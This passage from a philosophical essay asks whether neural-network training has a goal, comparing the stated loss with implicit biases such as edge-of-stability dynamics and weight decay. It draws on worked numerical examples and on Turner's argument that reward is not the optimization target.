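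They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one reflects the relation between a system and the model someone uses to describe it. Dennett can accept much of this. He allows that two interpretations may predict a system about equally well, and says that finding one pattern doesn't rule out another. But how well each description predicts a given set of runs is still objective, and new experiments can break ties between descriptions. In the table above, runs from (1, 1) separated "smallest" from "nearest".

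This reply defends the objectivity of the scores, but it doesn't show that the process has a single goal. The scores rank only the descriptions somebody thought to compare, on outcomes somebody chose to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures only where they fit.

### A goal that changes with the settings

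MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might continue to predict behaviour when conditions change. Many implicit biases do badly by this standard because they change with the training settings. For the stated loss *x*²/2, the modified loss is 0.525*x*² at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.55*x*² at 0.2. Engineers often lower the learning rate during a run, so if the modified loss were the goal, the goal would keep changing while the stated loss stayed the same. Cattaneo and Shigida predict that, with Adam, changing the batch size can even reverse the effect of a memory setting on the bias.

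Defenders of the view can include the training settings in the description. Barrett and Dherin's formula for the modified loss already contains the learning rate, so one short expression covers many runs. Similarly, "nearest to the start" holds for starting points where "smallest" fails. A goal can reasonably depend on circumstances, and MacDermott and colleagues allow for agents whose goals depend on the instructions they receive. But this works only while the description stays short and accurate, and the modified loss is badly wrong when the steps are so large that the run diverges.

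Divergence raises a further difficulty. In the two-parameter problem, gradient descent converges at learning rates below 0.4. At 0.5, the loss grows without limit, so the function that best describes where this run goes is one that rewards high loss. MacDermott and colleagues' basic measure treats raising a quantity as just as goal-directed as lowering it, though they also describe a version that distinguishes the two. Yet anyone who has read the code would say that the run is failing to reduce the loss. A defender can reach the same conclusion by considering many learning rates together, since the best short description of all the runs is that they reduce the loss unless the steps are too large. That reply seems right, but it means a single run doesn't determine its own goal.

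To avoid triviality, then, the view should count a description as a goal only if it is much shorter than the outcomes it predicts and keeps predicting them when we change the starting point and the settings. The known biases do unevenly by this test:

| Description | Is it short? | Does it survive changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Low stated loss | Yes | Yes, for any start and update rule in the two-parameter problem, if the run converges |
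| Smallest perfect fit | Yes | No, it fails when gradient descent starts away from zero |
| Nearest perfect fit | Yes | Yes, for gradient descent on linear regression, but not for Adam |
| Modified loss | Yes, for plain gradient descent | Only while the steps are small enough |
| Largest margin | Yes | Partly, since each update rule has its own norm, and tiny constants can change it in very long runs |
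| Bias of a single ReLU neuron | No explicit function of the parameters exists | Does not apply |

The best examples come from linear models, where the proofs are strongest. Large networks may have equally compact biases that nobody has found, but the result for the ReLU neuron shows that we can't assume they do. Where no compact description of the bias exists, the stated loss is, on this view, still the best available summary of where training goes, even though we can't tell from it which perfect fit the run will reach.

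## The case that neither is a goal of the process

On the no-goal view, the training process aims at nothing, so neither the stated loss nor an implicit bias is its goal. The stated loss is like a thermostat's target temperature, in that only the person who set it wants a warm room. The loss, the update rule and the starting point all help cause the final parameters, and people use all three to get the networks they want.

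### Reward as a signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes a person who trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. People usually call what the button delivers a "reward", which suggests that it measures how good the result is. Turner proposes "cognition-updater" instead, because pressing the button physically changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations.

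Most of the essay is about the trained AI, which Turner expects to care about things like trash and not primarily about reward. The later debate has stayed on that subject. The main hypotheses that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed in December 2025 were all about what will motivate the trained system.

But Turner also says that reward itself, unlike a utility function, does not rank outcomes by how good they are. It reinforces some of the network's habits, and is "therefore not an optimization target at all". Turner briefly extends this point to losses, whose updates "deform the agent's cognition into a new shape".

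Reward shaping, which Turner mentions in a footnote, is good evidence for this. Programmers often add small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. They might give the tidying AI a tenth of a point for moving towards the trash, although nobody cares whether it approaches trash that it never picks up.

Training can still steer by reward even if reward doesn't measure value. A heat-seeking missile steers by the heat it detects, although that reading doesn't measure how good it would be to hit the aircraft. So Turner's argument removes one reason for calling reward a target, but it doesn't show that training isn't directed at reward. In the comments, Turner even describes a basic form of reinforcement learning as "optimizing the model in the direction of historically observed rewards", and denies only that the resulting model must itself be optimizing for reward.

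### Replies to Turner

Several commenters wanted to keep using the word "target" to describe training. Richard Ngo distinguished the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces, and disliked the essay's title for implying that there was only one. Another commenter suggested that Turner and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had been discussing different things, since reward could be the target of training without being the target of the trained policy. Turner answered that Bengio had meant the trained policies. Turner may be right about Bengio, but the distinction between the two targets still holds.

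Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimization with Hubinger, thought the disagreement was about words. He accepted Turner's account of how reward changes a network, but asked what more we learn about the mechanism by saying that reward isn't an objective. He considered it a metaphor to say that training is "trying" to do something. Turner compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red. Neither named a parameter update that the other would have predicted differently. Two people can agree on every step of a training run and still disagree about whether it had a goal, so their disagreement must be about what a goal requires.

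Daniel Filan defended a survey's statement that an agent's job is to maximise reinforcement. He wrote that this is the agent's job in the sense that people would look for another training algorithm if the current one didn't do it. A job in this sense depends on the people who would switch algorithms.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a post responding to Turner, attributes the goal of high reward to the researchers who design the algorithms. Even they care how it is achieved. A hand-written program can beat a particular Atari game without much difficulty, but researchers want methods that need little data and computing power and work on many tasks. High reward on one game is mostly a sign that they have found such a method.

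### Borrowed purposes

If the purpose of training comes from its users, the same program can have different purposes. A shop could run the clothing tutorial's code to sort its stock, while the tutorial's writers run it to teach beginners, and every update could be the same in both runs.

In an essay on how developers could become confident that a system is safe, Hubinger uses *training goal* to mean a description of the model they want, and *training rationale* to mean their reasons for expecting training to produce it. For the agent that learns to run mazes, the training goal might be an agent that goes to doors of any colour. The reward for reaching a door is part of the method for producing that agent, and the method is poor if every door in training is red.

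According to a short summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), Turner criticises the plan of capturing what we want in a loss function and then getting the AI to care only about that. If a loss is a tool for shaping a network, it doesn't have to describe what anyone wants.

Implicit biases can have borrowed purposes too. An engineer who chooses Muon because of the fits it tends to find is using its bias as a tool, just as they use the loss. An engineer who chooses Adam out of habit isn't using its bias this way, although that bias affects the result just as much. So whether something is written in the code doesn't determine whether it has a borrowed purpose.

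But a thing can have a purpose that it got from someone else. When a manager asks an employee to find a cheaper supplier, the goal comes from the manager, and the employee then has it too.

The goal of a process can also differ from what the process is useful for. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright said their goal is to keep the light constant, which biologists can establish by experimenting with lamps, whereas the behaviour's function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely something like avoiding predators, but agrees that it can differ from the goal.

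Training looks similar to the plankton case. People value it because the resulting network works on new pictures, but training fits the network to whatever labels it is given. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports that networks learned even random labels, which taught them nothing useful about new pictures. If the lamps show that plankton have a goal of their own, it's hard to see why the random labels don't show that training has one too.

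People can't give a process a goal just by caring about the result. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't make the marble and bowl goal-directed. So to decide whether training has a goal, we have to look at what the process does, regardless of who is using it.

### Recovering from a disturbance

Traditionally, a system counts as having a goal only if it gets back on course when something disturbs it. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* bases its definition of optimization on this idea. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way.

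Flint's example of an optimizing system is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)², starting from 1. If someone pauses the program and changes *x* to 3, the program moves *x* back towards √2 when it resumes. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

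Flint isn't quite right that the program can start from any number. With the step size in Flint's code, changing *x* to −1 sends it to −√2. Changing *x* to 0 makes the program stop immediately, because the slope there is zero, and changing *x* to 30 makes it diverge. These cases don't contradict the definition, because Flint allows that a system may recover from only a limited range of states.

The stated loss and the implicit bias can do differently on this test. In the two-parameter problem, gradient descent from (0, 0) settles at (0.2, 0.4), the smallest perfect fit. Suppose that we then overwrite the parameters and let the run continue:

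| Parameters changed to | Run settles at | Perfect fit? | Smallest perfect fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | (0.84, 0.08) | Yes | No |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | Yes | No |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | No |

Gradient descent always returns to a perfect fit, but it has no tendency to return to the smallest one. With respect to size, it behaves like the satellite.

Some biases do recover after a disturbance, but recovery can be very slow. In the classification example with a score of *a* + 2*b*, gradient descent approaches the direction (1, 2) from any start, including wherever a disturbance leaves it. With a learning rate of 0.1, however, a run that starts at (1, 0) needs about 18 million updates to reach (4, 6), where *b* is still only 1.5 times *a*.

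The recovery test therefore counts against the no-goal view, at least for the stated loss. But a marble in a bowl also passes the test, since it returns to the bottom from any side and after any moderate push, and hardly anyone thinks a marble has a goal.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble by also requiring that independent variables govern the system. On one reading Bedau considers, this means that at least two independent forces must restore the system to its goal. The body meets this condition when it keeps blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. Bedau's counterexample is a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet. Gravity and the magnet both pull the pendulum back to its lowest point, but adding a magnet surely can't give it a goal.

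Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system and sets aside the question of whether optimization requires intentions. Someone who holds the no-goal view can therefore agree that training optimizes.

By another of Flint's measures, however, training is more like a robot than a ball. A tiny change to a robot's memory can send it to a different destination, while no tiny change to a ball will make it roll somewhere else. Changing one stored answer redirects a training run in the same way, but so does changing the name of the update rule, which can lead the run to a different perfect fit. This measure therefore doesn't favour the loss over the bias.

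### Getting round an obstacle

*Without Miracles* quotes a harder test from the psychologist William James. A frog at the bottom of a jar of water swims straight up for air. If someone turns another jar of water upside down over the frog, it explores until it finds a way down and around the rim. Air bubbles in the same position stay pressed against the glass.

Gradient descent can get stuck like the bubbles. One example is the model that multiplies its two parameters, with a correct answer of 1. Starting from (1, −1), where the loss is 2, the first update at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters to (0.8, −0.8), and later updates slowly approach (0, 0). Both slopes are zero there, so the parameters get no further, although the loss is still 0.5 and (1, 1) would fit perfectly.

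A push to (0.01, 0.01) would free it, and in real training the noise from random batches often provides such a push. But a gust of wind could also knock a marble out of a dent. The frog swims away from the surface in order to reach it, whereas an ordinary update never raises the loss in order to lower it later.

This matters less if "alternative routes" means only what Nagel meant, which is that a system must be able to reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. Gradient descent can do that, but the marble can too.

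### Responding to whether the steps work

We might also expect a system with a goal to respond to whether its actions are helping. Gradient descent predicts the effect of each step but never checks it, so it can't detect when a prediction is wrong.

Suppose a bug reverses the sign of the slope for *b* in the two-parameter problem. From (0, 0), the first update goes to (0.1, −0.2) instead of (0.1, 0.2), and the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.845. The loop keeps applying the faulty correction, just as a thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a hot room, and the error grows by 30% with every update.

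An engineer watching the loss would soon stop the run and look for the bug, so the system that responds to failure includes the engineer. Flint recommends considering whole systems, and compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The engineer and the training loop together recover from far more than the loop does alone. But they recover progress towards a useful network, and the engineer will change the loss if that helps. This seems to me the best argument that the loss is only an instrument.

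### Selection or control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two clusters. A *selection* process tries options, gets feedback on how good they are, and then outputs one. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every move it makes affects the outcome.

Demski classifies gradient descent as selection, but adds that the part of a search that chooses what to try next works like a controller. In the two-parameter problem, a single update looks a lot like a thermostat, because it measures the gap between the prediction and the correct answer and moves the parameters to shrink it.

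The best definition Demski finds for distinguishing selection from control depends partly on what people care about. Someone who trains a network for later use cares only about the final version, so the run counts as selection. If a company trained the same network live on its website, customers would have to use every intermediate version, so the run would count as control. Demski still thinks this definition misses something, and considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process.

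The example supports part of the no-goal view, because the same loop can fall into either cluster depending on its use. But the loop shrinks the gap between prediction and answer in both cases.

### How much does a goal require?

The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland distinguished goal-seeking systems from goal-directed ones. A goal-seeking system reaches an end that it doesn't represent, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the end guides what the system does.

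By this distinction, gradient descent at most seeks the smallest perfect fit, since nothing in the code represents that fit. The stated loss is harder to classify, because the computer stores the correct answer and uses the difference between that answer and the prediction to guide each update. Training is therefore goal-directed if a stored number can represent a goal, but not if the representation has to be mental. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between scientists and philosophers, McFarland questioned whether even the study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour.

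The biologist Ernst Mayr counted more processes as goal-directed. Okasha explains that these included the salmon's journey home and even the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, because an evolved program guides each of them to an endpoint where it stops. Training code is also a program, although engineers wrote it. But it often lacks that kind of endpoint. For example, the clothing tutorial stops after ten passes through the data, whatever the loss is by then.

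Other accounts require much more. Bedau argues that definitions like Nagel's fail because they leave out value. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground goals in how an autonomous system maintains itself. Training has no goal by that standard, because the training loop doesn't keep itself running and doesn't benefit from a low loss. The standard also plausibly explains why a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal and a marble doesn't.

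The no-goal view is strongest if goals require self-maintenance, but that requirement would also mean that guided missiles and chess programs have no goals. A guided missile destroys itself when it succeeds, and a chess program gains nothing by winning, even though it compares possible moves and chooses those most likely to lead to a win. Demski regards such programs as clearly agent-like, and thinks that things start to become agent-like well before they search this explicitly.

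The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought it pointless to look for the point at which machines really want things. In the *Intentions* section of *The Society of Mind*, he describes a "difference-engine", which combines a description of an outcome with a mechanism that keeps working until it achieves that outcome. He notes that we can perfectly predict a rolling ball by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy.

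If Minsky is right, there is no fact about whether training has a goal, so the no-goal view is wrong to claim that it really lacks one. Okasha describes a less drastic possibility, that talk of goals can be a useful way of thinking without being literally true. Either way, people who reserve the word "goal" for living things will need another word for the difference between a perfect fit, which gradient descent restores after a disturbance, and the smallest perfect fit, which it doesn't.

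## Two tests: conflict, and writing the bias into the code

In the two-parameter problem, where the model predicts *a* + 2*b* and the answer is 1, the stated loss and the implicit bias never conflict, because the smallest perfect fit has the same loss as any other perfect fit. To find out whether a bias competes with the loss, we need a case where training can reach either a lower loss or more of what the bias favours, but not both. We can also write a bias into the code, so that the program computes it, and check whether anything changes.

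### Ties and trade-offs

Someone who always books the cheapest flight might usually fly in the morning because the airline lists morning flights first. That doesn't show that they want to fly in the morning. Paying £50 extra for a morning flight would be much better evidence.

In this sense, the bias towards small parameters only breaks ties. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4), where the loss is zero. When we added a small penalty on size to the loss, the minimum moved to about (0.198, 0.396), where the prediction is 0.99. So, unlike the implicit bias, the explicit penalty gives up a little accuracy to make the parameters smaller.

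When each update uses the whole dataset, the implicit penalty on steep slopes also only breaks ties, because it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Barrett and Dherin show that even a poor local minimum of the loss remains one once we add the penalty, so the penalty can't hold a run above a minimum or help it escape a bad one.

### When batches disagree

Training on batches can produce a real trade-off. The extra penalty that Smith and colleagues derived can shift the minimum of the loss, unless the model can fit every training example perfectly.

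Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and two training examples. The loss on one is *w*²/2, which is lowest at *w* = 0, and the loss on the other is 3(*w* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at *w* = 1. The average of the two losses is lowest at *w* = 0.75. If each batch holds one example, and each pass through the data uses both in a random order, *w* at the end of a pass settles around a different average:

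| Learning rate | Long-run average of *w* | Prediction of the modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.767 |
| 0.2 | 0.794 | 0.780 |

The penalty on the batches' squared slopes is lowest at *w* = 0.9, so it pulls *w* above the value that minimises the loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, this raises the loss at the average position only slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.1879. If *w* = 1 fitted both examples perfectly, the penalty would not conflict with the loss or raise it.

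Smith and colleagues also found a trade-off between training accuracy and test accuracy in a real network. They trained an image classifier for 6,400 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, keeping the learning rate constant in each run. Accuracy on the training pictures was highest at a learning rate of 1/1024, but accuracy on the test pictures was highest at 1/64, which is 16 times larger. The slope penalty may account for part of this, but the cause is less clear here because a large constant learning rate also keeps the parameters bouncing around a minimum instead of settling into it.

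### A valley that gets too steep

Large steps can keep training away from a lower loss even without batches. We can see this in a model with two parameters, *x* and *s*, and the following loss:

```
loss = s·x²/2 + (s - 11)²/2
```

This describes a valley that runs in the *s* direction. The floor is at *x* = 0, and the walls get steeper as *s* increases. The lowest point is at *x* = 0 and *s* = 11, where the loss is zero.

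With a learning rate of 0.2, each step of gradient descent multiplies *x* by 1 − 0.2*s*. When *s* is 10, this factor is −1, so *x* jumps to the opposite wall and lands just as far from the floor. When *s* is above 10, each jump is bigger than the last. The general limit is 2 divided by the learning rate. Researchers compare this limit with the *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. On the floor of this valley, the sharpness is *s*.

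A run that starts at *x* = 1 and *s* = 6 first moves towards the lowest point. The size of *x* falls below 0.02, and *s* rises past 10 to about 10.98. By then *x* is alternating in sign and growing in size. But the slope in the *s* direction includes *x*²/2, so large swings in *x* push *s* back down. *s* drops to about 9.57, the swings shrink, and *s* rises again. The run eventually settles at *s* = 10, with *x* alternating between about 1.41 and −1.41.

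The loss at both of those points is 10.5, of which 10 comes from the swings and 0.5 from *s* being 10 instead of 11. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20 and the run goes straight to the lowest point. So in this example the bias determines the outcome when it conflicts with the loss, although no line of the code explicitly limits *s*.

### The edge of stability

Researchers reported in 2021 that gradient descent on neural networks typically behaves like this, and named it the *edge of stability*. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small image network trained with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness rose to 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate and the loss went up, but the run didn't diverge, because the oscillations brought the sharpness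 back down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long run.

The mechanism is the same as in the valley. When the parameters oscillate across a steep valley, the average slope they meet contains an extra term, and following it reduces the sharpness. Larger oscillations strengthen this effect, which Cohen and colleagues describe as automatic negative feedback. A system with a goal should recover from disturbances. After we move the parameters, gradient descent doesn't restore the smallest perfect fit, but it does bring the sharpness back below its limit.

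Cohen and colleagues derived a smooth curve, called a *central flow*, that follows the average position of the oscillating parameters. It goes straight downhill until the sharpness reaches the limit. After that, it continues without the part of the movement that would raise the sharpness further. In the valley, the central flow stops at *x* = 0 and *s* = 10. It also predicts that the average of *x*² will be 2, which matches swings of 1.41.

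They tested this on three kinds of image network, trained on 1,000 photographs, and three kinds of sequence model, trained to sort short lists of numbers. In each test, they ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same parameters. The two generally stayed close, whereas ordinary smooth descent on the loss drifted away from gradient descent once the sharpness reached its limit. Adding Barrett and Dherin's slope penalty to smooth descent hardly helped, so the modified loss leaves out most of what large steps do in these networks.

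Cohen and colleagues derived the method with informal arguments, and it covers only training on the full dataset. It becomes less accurate at very large learning rates, on networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, such as ReLU, and often with cross-entropy loss. Their version also left out momentum. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, have since derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW, and report that these flows track real training runs on representative networks.

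### Does the bias beat the loss?

Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow for gradient descent, and that at any point the loss falls no faster than it would without the limit on sharpness. So the loss determines which way the parameters move within the region the bias allows.

This is a real trade-off, but it isn't a general preference for flat regions. Below the limit, the central flow follows the loss downhill. If we change the 11 in the valley's loss to 9, for example, gradient descent goes to *s* = 9 and stays there, even though the valley is flatter at lower values of *s*.

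The outcome also depends on the learning rate, which engineers usually change during a run. Lowering it raises the limit enough for the run to reach the lowest point in the valley, and also shrinks the oscillations. Cohen and colleagues compare the loss along the central flow with the loss after an engineer has lowered the learning rate, because both exclude most of the loss that the oscillations add.

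Update rules that adapt their step sizes stay within a stability limit and also influence where the parameters go. Scalar RMSProp is a simplified relative of Adam that has no momentum and divides all the slopes by one shared number. At the edge of stability, that number adjusts until the step size is about 2 divided by the current sharpness, which is the largest stable step. The learning rate then controls how strongly the oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, rather than directly setting the step size.

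A higher learning rate can therefore slow down progress on the loss at first. But flatter regions allow larger steps, so the loss often falls faster over a longer period. Cohen and colleagues checked this by running a version of the central flow without the push towards flatter regions, and it reduced the loss more slowly over the long run. They saw the same result with RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

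So whether the bias conflicts with the loss can depend on how long we watch. Scalar RMSProp gives up some immediate progress and gains from this later, a little like the frog that swims away from the surface to reach it. But it doesn't work out in advance that the detour will help, as we might expect a planner to.

### Weight decay and the norm penalty

The simplest bias to write into code is a preference for small parameters. Programmers commonly either add a penalty for large parameters to the loss or use *weight decay*, a term in the update rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

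Suppose a parameter is 2, the slope of the loss is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the strength of the decay is 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 times the parameter squared, which has a slope of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Under gradient descent, the two programs do the same thing:

```
penalty in the loss:    2 - 0.1·(1 + 0.5·2)        = 1.8
decay in the update:    2 - 0.1·1 - 0.1·0.5·2      = 1.8
```

This is awkward for the view that the stated loss alone is the goal. The penalty is part of the stated loss in one program but not the other, yet the programs differ only in the position of a pair of brackets. A defender of the view could reply that the decay line is the slope of the penalty, written by hand, just as "probabilities minus target" is the slope of cross-entropy. If so, both programs represent the same penalty, and the goal can lie partly in the update rule.

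Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that the two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent, including on batches. They write the decay as a fixed fraction per step, which would be 5% here. The matching penalty is 5% divided by the learning rate, so a given penalty matches the decay at only one learning rate. If we double the learning rate to 0.2 and change nothing else, the program with the penalty moves the parameter to 1.6, and the program with the 5% decay moves it to 1.7.

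With other update rules, the two methods differ even if we scale the decay by the learning rate, as modern versions do. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that momentum is enough to break the equivalence. The table starts from the same parameter of 2 and keeps the slope of the loss at 1:

| Update rule | Penalty in the loss | Decay in the update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, after one step | 1.8 | 1.8 |
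| Momentum of 0.9, after two steps | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Adam, after one step | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Momentum carries part of the penalty's slope into the next step, but it doesn't carry over any of the decay. Adam's first step has the same length whatever the size of the slope, so the parameter would have moved to 1.9 even without the penalty.

In later steps, Adam divides the slopes of the penalty and the loss by the same number. If that number is 1 for one parameter and 10 for another, the penalty shrinks the first parameter ten times as strongly. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore apply the decay without this division, in the update rule now called AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical decay for training large language models.

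*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that people had widely adopted AdamW without a good explanation of why it works better. The paper suggests that AdamW keeps different parts of the network turning at similar rates.

AdamW's decay is hard to fit into either the stated loss or the implicit biases. A line of code explicitly shrinks the parameters, so we don't need a proof to find the decay, but it isn't equivalent to adding any fixed penalty to the loss. Without momentum, AdamW's step is the one we would get by adding a penalty whose strength for each parameter is 0.1 times Adam's current divisor, then dividing the resulting gradient by that divisor. The divisors change throughout the run, so the penalty does too.

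### Adding the slope penalty to the loss

Researchers have also found implicit penalties by analysis and then added them to the loss. Barrett and Dherin did this with the penalty on squared slopes as a control experiment, because raising the learning rate strengthens the implicit penalty but also changes other things. Adding the penalty to the loss lets a programmer choose its strength freely and keep the steps small. When they trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, the explicit penalty raised its test accuracy by more than 12%.

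Smith and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison using the version of the penalty for batches. They trained one set of networks on the ordinary loss at different learning rates, and another set at a small learning rate of 1/512 with different strengths of the explicit penalty. They trained seven networks at each setting and averaged the results of the best five. If the implicit penalty explains why large learning rates help, the best explicit strength should be about the same as the best learning rate. The best value was 1/64 for both.

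With the penalty in the loss, large learning rates also lost most of their advantage. A learning rate of 1/256 now gave the best accuracy on both the training and the test pictures. The main practical drawback was that differentiating the penalty typically made training take five to ten times as much computation.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) used the whole training set for every update, rather than batches, and added explicit regularization. Their networks performed about as well on CIFAR-10 as networks trained on batches, although many researchers had believed that the implicit bias of batch training was essential for doing well on new data. The paper concluded that explicit regularization can completely replace the implicit kind.

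These results show that an explicit term can have the same effect as an implicit bias, at least on small image tasks. They don't show that the two kinds of training follow the same path, because two networks can have the same test accuracy but very different parameters.

Cohen and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. Adding the slope penalty to the loss also changes how sharply the loss can curve before gradient descent becomes unstable. They trained a network with a learning rate of 0.01 and an explicit penalty meant to imitate a learning rate of 0.04. The sharpness levelled off at about 78, whereas without the penalty it would have levelled off at 200. So the explicit penalty strengthened a separate implicit bias, which might explain the improved results of Geiping and colleagues.

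The imitation wasn't exact either, because a learning rate of 0.04 would have put the limit at 50. Cohen and colleagues predict that a program that followed the penalised loss smoothly, without large steps, would not do better on new data. If they are right, Barrett and Dherin's control experiment has the same problem, because it also used ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss.

An explicit slope penalty doesn't exactly reproduce gradient descent's implicit bias, even in a model that just multiplies its two parameters, *a* and *b*, and whose correct answer is 1. Starting from (2, 0), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 ended where *a*² + *b*² was 3.65. If we instead smoothly follow the loss plus the explicit penalty downhill from the same point, *a*² + *b*² never ends below about 4.25, however strong we make the penalty. From other starting points, the explicit penalty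 can go further than the implicit bias. Barrett and Dherin found cases where a strong explicit penalty led to the flattest perfect fits, while gradient descent would have needed a learning rate so large that it diverged to reach them.

### Same path, different programs

Cohen and colleagues describe a better match. They say that at the edge of stability, the average path of Scalar RMSProp is essentially the same as that of a program that measures the sharpness at every step, adds a sharpness penalty to the loss, and takes the largest stable step. Measuring the sharpness takes extra computation, whereas Scalar RMSProp needs only one gradient per step. If both programs follow essentially the same average path, does the one that computes the penalty have a goal that the other lacks?

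The valley makes this easier to examine, because we can write three programs that end at the same average position:

- The *plain program* is gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2.
- The *fixed-cap program* uses a learning rate of 0.01, and sets *s* back to 10 whenever it goes above 10.
- The *tied-cap program* starts with a learning rate of 0.2, but replaces each step with twenty small ones. It also calculates a cap by dividing 2 by the learning rate, and sets *s* back to the cap whenever it goes above it.

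The programs come apart when we change the learning rate:

| Change | Plain | Fixed cap | Tied cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *s* = 10 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 10 |
| Halve the learning rate | *s* = 11 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 11 |
| Move the lowest point to *s* = 9 | *s* = 9 | *s* = 9 | *s* = 9 |

The slope penalty shows the same contrast. Doubling the learning rate doubles the strength of the implicit penalty but leaves an explicit one unchanged. This is some evidence that computing a bias explicitly makes it more like a goal, because we expect a goal to stay the same when the means of pursuing it change. For example, someone who wants to keep their house at 20 degrees still wants that after buying a bigger heater.

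But the tied-cap program computes its cap and still behaves like the plain program. So the learning rate test can show whether a limit depends on the learning rate, but not whether the code represents that limit. The effects of a penalty written into the loss can also depend on the learning rate. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the explicit penalty lowered the limit on sharpness to 78 at a learning rate of 0.01. With the same penalty and a learning rate of 0.005, their formula gives a limit of about 119.

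People who think the goal has to be explicit would say that both capped programs aim at the lowest loss within a cap, while the plain program just aims at the lowest loss. In their view, the cap guides the capped programs but only describes what the plain program does. They can also point out that a programmer can raise the cap in the tied-cap program by changing the 2 to a 3, without affecting the speed of training. The plain program has no line that sets a cap, so a programmer can move its limit only by changing the learning rate, which also changes the length of every step.

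That is a good reason to care whether a bias is in the code, but I don't think it shows that the programs have different goals. Being easy to edit helps the programmer, but it doesn't change what the program does unless someone edits it.

On the view that the goal is whatever best describes where training goes, the plain and tied-cap programs share a goal and the fixed-cap program has a different one, regardless of how their code differs. The edge of stability strengthens this view, because "the lowest loss that gradient descent can reach with a sharpness of at most 2 divided by the learning rate" is a short description that still works at many learning rates where the modified loss fails.

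However, the same facts also fit if the plain program's only goal is a low loss and it can't stay where the loss curves too sharply for its step size. When we halve the learning rate, it moves straight to *s* = 11, which we would expect if something had been holding it back, but not if its goal had included staying at 10. A sharpness limit therefore looks more like an obstacle than part of a goal. So does a cap in the code, since deleting that line would also let *s* rise to 11. Scalar RMSProp is a better candidate for having a second goal, because it keeps pushing towards flatter regions instead of only stopping at a limit.

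On the no-goal view, none of the three programs has a goal, and the table describes three mechanisms that respond differently to changes. The engineer, however, may well have a goal. An engineer who picks a learning rate of 0.2 to keep *s* at 10 or below has the same purpose as one who writes a cap. Engineers who raise the learning rate to improve test accuracy at the expense of training accuracy are also using an implicit bias, even if they have never heard of it.

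## Whether natural selection has fitness as its goal

Nobody designed natural selection or wrote down a quantity for it to improve. Yet biologists often describe it as maximising fitness, or expected reproductive success, and people often use that description in arguments about AI. We can use mathematics and observation to determine whether selection raises fitness. But even if it does, fitness may not be its goal, because a process can lead to a result without aiming at it, as when water runs downhill to the sea.

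### Selection without a score

Suppose a flask holds 1,000 cells each of two types of bacteria, and the second type absorbs sugar slightly faster. A day later, after some cells have divided and others have died, there are 1,000 cells of the first type and 1,100 of the second. A biologist can count them and report fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1. The biologist can also use a model to predict the next day's mixture by multiplying each type's share by its fitness and dividing by the mean fitness. Nothing in the flask does this calculation. The cells absorb sugar, divide and die, and the second type becomes more common as a result.

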